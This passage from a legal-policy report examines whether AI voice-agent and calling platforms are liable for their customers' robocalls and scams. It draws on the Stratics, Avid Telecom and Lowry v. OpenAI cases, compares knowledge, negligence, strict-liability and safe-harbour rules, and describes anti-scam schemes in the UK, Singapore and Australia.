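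The Justice Department sued Stratics Networks on the FTC's behalf in February 2023. Stratics' terms required customers to obey telemarketing law, but as TransNexus' *Platform provider in trouble for customers' robocalls* points out, this did not prevent the lawsuit. Stratics argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2023), among other things, that it had permanently closed the accounts more than two years earlier without any government involvement.

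The judge dismissed the claim against Stratics in March 2024 on a different ground. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The judge reasoned in three steps:

1. Stratics ran a protected kind of service, because many customers used its software to reach its servers.
2. The claim treated Stratics as a publisher. The telemarketing rule applies only to sales messages, so Stratics' liability depended on what the messages said.
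3. Stratics' customers had recorded the messages, and Stratics had only distributed them.

At the hearing, the judge asked whether Stratics could have identified the illegal messages without reviewing their content. The government offered no method, as the company's lawyers emphasise in Troutman's *Ringless Voicemail Service Provider Protected by Strong Ruling on Section 230 Immunity* (2024). Traffic data could have given warning signs, but would not have shown whether a message was selling something.

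The law professor Eric Goldman agreed that Section 230 should apply but found the court's reasoning messy. In his blog post *"Ringless Voicemail" Vendor Wins Section 230 Defense Against FTC*, he expected the FTC to appeal and thought the appeals court might analyse the case differently. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2025) listed no appeal by the end of 2025. This doesn't mean the government has accepted the ruling, since it would normally have to wait for the rest of the case to finish before appealing. The claims against Atlas and another company were still going on, and the court had not yet ruled on requests to decide them without a trial.

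The ruling does not bind other judges, and other providers have settled. XCast Labs, an internet-calling company, accepted a court order to resolve similar claims that it assisted illegal telemarketing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit Against Telecommunications Service Provider*.

#### Why an AI platform has a weaker defence

Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the unlawful content. Stratics' customers recorded every word of their messages, but an AI platform's operator usually writes only instructions, from which the platform's model generates the sentences.

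Mondaq's *How to survive a Section 230 defense* describes a case in which Meta's own tools allegedly helped shape the text of fraudulent ads. The court found that this, if proven, would remove Meta's Section 230 protection. An AI agent normally contributes more of the wording than a tool that improves an existing ad. An agent platform could reply that its model only carried out the operator's plan, and that argument would be strongest if the operator supplied the exact false statements.

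Section 230 also offers little protection against a TCPA claim. The Stratics judge compared the case with an earlier one in which Section 230 did not protect Twitter from a claim over unwanted texts, because the TCPA banned them regardless of what they said. A platform therefore needs to assess its protection separately for each part of its service.

| What the platform supplies | Is it likely to be the maker of the call? | Does Section 230 protect it from a telemarketing claim? |
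|---|---|---|
| It plays the operator's recording to the operator's list | Probably not | Yes, if other courts follow the Stratics ruling |
| Its agent supplies the voice and the words | Probably not on that basis alone | Doubtful |
| Its software decides whom to call and when | Quite possibly | Depends on who supplied the words |
| It provides call lists and changes displayed numbers to avoid blocking | Possibly | Doubtful, because this is the platform's own conduct |

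These are predictions, since the cases so far concern older technology.

### The states' case against Avid Telecom

In May 2023 the attorneys general of 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, an internet-calling company in Arizona. They also sued its owner, Michael Lansky, and a vice president, Stacey Reeves.

The complaint alleges that Avid made or attempted more than 24.5 billion calls between the end of 2018 and January 2023, as Munger reported in *THE ANTI-ROBOCALL LITIGATION TASK FORCE LAUNCHES ITS FIRST ATTACK*. That is about 16 million a day. Roughly 21 billion went to valid US numbers, and about 93% of those lasted less than 15 seconds. Avid also received at least 329 traceback notices, an average of one every four and a half days. The states also say that 7.8 billion calls went to people on the National Do Not Call Registry, according to WPR's *Wisconsin joins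 multi-state lawsuit against telecom provider over scam robocalls*.

The allegations about Avid's own conduct are more damaging than these warning signs, and none of them depends on Avid listening to calls. The states allege that it supplied customers with lists of people to call and with phone numbers they could rotate to avoid blocking. It also allegedly advised at least one business on running robocall campaigns. When law enforcement took action against the owner of one customer, Avid allegedly helped hide who owned the company that replaced it.

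Avid told WPR that it complies with the law, and complained that the attorneys general had not raised their concerns before suing.

In May 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case against Avid. Communications Litigation Today (2024) reported that the judge rejected the argument that, as a matter of law, Avid could never have initiated a call. Whether Avid was merely a carrier was a question of fact that the court could not decide without evidence.

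Reeves argued that she was an independent contractor with no control over the company. The states alleged that she managed settings for individual customers, including the routing and volume of their calls. The judge let the claims against her continue because the allegations would be grounds for liability if proven, but the court has not decided whether they are true. An employee of an AI platform who knowingly raises a suspicious operator's call limit could face a similar claim.

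The parties were still gathering evidence more than three years after the case began. *DISCOVERY DENIED!* (The Dame, 2026) reports that a ruling on 14 July 2026 excused Maryland from testifying because four lead states would cover the same facts.

### Lowry v. OpenAI and Twilio

In a lawsuit reported in December 2025, a Virginia consumer, William Lowry, is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for texts sent by another company. That company, Fresh Start Group, sent the texts through numbers obtained from Twilio, according to The National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS???* (2025). Lowry wants to represent everyone on the National Do Not Call Registry who received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform without having given OpenAI consent. No ruling on these claims had been reported by early December 2026.

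The article puts OpenAI's theoretical exposure at more than a trillion dollars by guessing that the company's customers make hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day and that 1% are illegal. That 1% would be a few million calls and texts, not the "tens of millions" in the article. The article also predicts "massive hurdles" and that no court would accept such a broad class.

Anyone suing OpenAI must first link it to the texts. If Fresh Start chose the recipients and started the campaign, it resembles the TextMe user in the FCC's example. The do-not-call provisions also let people sue over repeated calls made "by or on behalf of the same entity", which fits the advertiser better than the developer of a model it used.

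Courts also disagree about whether these provisions cover texts. Hogan Lovells describes a growing number of decisions holding that a "telephone call" does not include a text. But in April 2026 a federal court in Arizona took the opposite view in a case about 350 marketing texts to one man, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026). The defendants were a convenience store chain and a mobile marketing company. At the maximum of $500 per text before tripling, the claim would be worth $175,000.

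The National Law Review article suggests that Lowry might succeed by showing that OpenAI "knew or should have known" about widespread violations. That would help his case, but he would still have to connect OpenAI to the sending of the texts. A platform that stores the contact list, schedules the messages and sends them would have a harder time making OpenAI's argument.

### Proposals to cover the suppliers of scam tools

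In February 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. At the same time, it proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals and to companies that supply tools for impersonation. A supplier would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use its product for unlawful impersonation.

The proposal would have extended liability to password scams, because it did not require a sale. "Reason to know" is also easier to prove than conscious avoidance. If an agent's instructions told it to claim to be from a particular bank, the platform could hardly argue that it had no reason to check the operator's connection with that bank. The proposal would have pushed platforms to review instructions, though it might also have led them to reject honest contractors that call on a bank's behalf.

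The FTC had not adopted the supplier provision by the end of 2025. Its litigation report from that time still cites the original rule on governments and businesses. The report also lists a 2025 suit against Air AI, which sold AI calling software, but that case is about the company's own claims to buyers and resellers, not fraudulent calls by its customers.

At least two relevant bills, both introduced late in 2025, were pending in Congress at the start of 2026. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. The AI Scam Prevention Act would ban using AI to imitate someone with intent to defraud. Both mainly target scammers, so they would do little to settle what a platform has to check. They will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

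### Whether monitoring creates liability

If liability depends on knowledge, a platform may seem safer if it never reads transcripts, because it can then truthfully say it did not know what an agent said. Scanning every call creates records, and a flag that nobody followed up could become evidence against the platform.

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, in part so that companies would not be punished for moderating. Where Section 230 applies, a platform can generally monitor without losing its protection. AI platforms still risk increasing their liability by monitoring, because their models help write the content.

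Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence under the telemarketing rule. A platform receives complaints, tracebacks and billing records whether or not it reads transcripts. The states in the Avid case argue that the company should have known from its call records that calls were illegal, even if it had never received a traceback. The rule requires at least conscious avoidance, which is a higher standard than "should have known", so the states may need more than the call records. But 329 traceback notices would make it much harder to believe that Avid didn't know.

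In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said that a company is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If courts apply that reasoning to telemarketing, a platform that stops storing an operator's transcripts after its third traceback would be at serious risk of being found wilfully blind. Giving every hospital zero data retention from the start, to protect confidentiality, would not by itself be wilful blindness.

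A flag alone doesn't mean the platform knows about fraud. In the earlier monitoring example, only 18% of the 2,440 flags were correct. The platform could reasonably say that one unreviewed flag did not prove fraud, but it would have trouble explaining why it had ignored all of them for a year. Reviewing them all would cost $24,400, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of the telemarketing rule.

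The legal worry is therefore a good reason to avoid collecting flags that nobody has time to read, but it doesn't justify forgoing monitoring. A platform should record what its reviewer checked, what they decided and why. If a cleared operator later turns out to be a fraudster, that record would be the platform's best evidence that it made an honest mistake.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

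Lawmakers could replace the knowledge test with one of several other rules. A negligence rule would make a platform pay for its operators' fraud if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability would make it pay however careful it was. A safe harbour would protect a platform that had carried out specified checks.

Suppose one in 100 new operators is fraudulent, and each fraudster takes $20,000 from victims before the platform closes the account. The average loss is $200 per new operator. An $80 check on each operator stops three quarters of the fraudsters, which reduces the average loss to $50. A second $80 check would stop half of the rest and save only another $25.

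| Rule | Cheapest course for the platform | Platform's cost per new operator | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for knowledge | Skip the check, if it has no reason for suspicion | $0 | $200 |
| Negligence | Make the first check | $80 | $50 |
| Strict liability | Make the first check and pay for the remaining fraud | $130 | $0 |
| Safe harbour for collecting a $5 form that stops nobody | Collect the form | $5 | $200 |

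Negligence and strict liability lead to the same check in this example, because the second check costs more than it saves. But the platform has to pay the remaining $50 only under strict liability. That gives it a reason to look for cheaper ways to reduce the $50, such as a low call limit for new accounts, but also a reason to turn away small customers. If the platform earns $20 a month from a clinic, it needs six and a half months to recover $130 under strict liability, compared with four months to recover $80 under negligence.

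Strict liability also works badly against platforms that can't pay damages. A company with few assets could accept every customer, collect fees for a year and close when the lawsuits arrive. Requiring platforms to carry insurance or post a bond would help, but either would make it harder for honest start-ups to enter the market.

The weakness of a negligence standard is that a platform may not learn what counted as reasonable care until a court decides years later. Telnyx made a similar complaint about the FCC's customer-checking rule. A platform worried about liability may then reject any unusual customer. After a fraud, courts can also see a warning sign that was much less obvious among thousands of honest accounts.

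A safe harbour gives platforms more certainty, but its value depends on what it requires. The TCPA already has one for do-not-call claims. A defendant can avoid liability by showing that it used due care to set up and follow reasonable procedures for preventing violations. This test is more flexible than a checklist, but it has some of the uncertainty of a negligence standard.

The most promising safe harbor for AI platforms would list minimum checks and withdraw protection from liability if a platform ignored a specific warning. The checks might include verifying the business, testing its claims about consent, limiting new accounts and answering traceback requests within 24 hours. If a bank reported that an agent was impersonating it, the platform could no longer rely on its sign-up checks. Regulators would also need to update the list, because a check that catches forged documents today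 may not work in two years.

### Sharing scam losses outside the United States

Since 7 October 2024, the United Kingdom has required payment companies to reimburse many victims of bank-transfer scams who paid through the main domestic payment systems, generally up to £85,000 per claim. The companies that sent and received the payment split the cost equally, though the victim's bank may deduct up to £100 from the reimbursement. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

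The scheme is close to strict liability for payment companies, which gives them a strong reason to delay suspicious transfers and close accounts that receive stolen money. An AI platform whose agent persuaded the victim to pay owes nothing under the scheme, so it has no matching reason to stop the call.

Since September 2025, another UK law has applied to large organisations, not just banks. An organisation can commit an offence if an employee, agent or other person acting on its behalf commits fraud intended to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The law could apply to a large company whose sales staff use AI agents to deceive customers. It would usually not make the platform responsible, because an operator is a customer and doesn't act on the platform's behalf.

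Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses from certain phishing scams based on whether banks and phone companies met fixed anti-scam duties. A bank that failed in its duties must cover the victim's loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. The bank's duties include a 12-hour delay on high-risk activity after a customer activates a new digital security token, and the phone company's include filtering texts for malicious links.

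Banks and phone companies can therefore know in advance exactly what they have to do. But the framework covers people who enter their details on a fake website, not those who read a password aloud to a caller. A scam carried out by a voice agent could fall entirely outside it, and AI platforms have no duties under it.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 is broader. It requires companies in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with maximum penalties of around A$50 million. The government chose banks, telecommunications companies and three digital services (social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging) as the first sectors. A company that only rents out AI agents does not clearly fit any of these, but one that also supplies phone lines might count as a telecommunications company. The government can also designate more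 sectors without passing a new law.

The Australian law also addresses the risk that a company will hesitate to stop a suspected scam because the customer might sue. While it investigates, a covered company can take proportionate action in good faith for up to 28 days without civil liability. It must promptly reverse the action if it finds no scam. A similar rule for AI platforms would make it safer to pause an operator's outgoing calls on the first day of an investigation, and would give an honest operator, such as a clinic, a legal deadline for having its calls restored.
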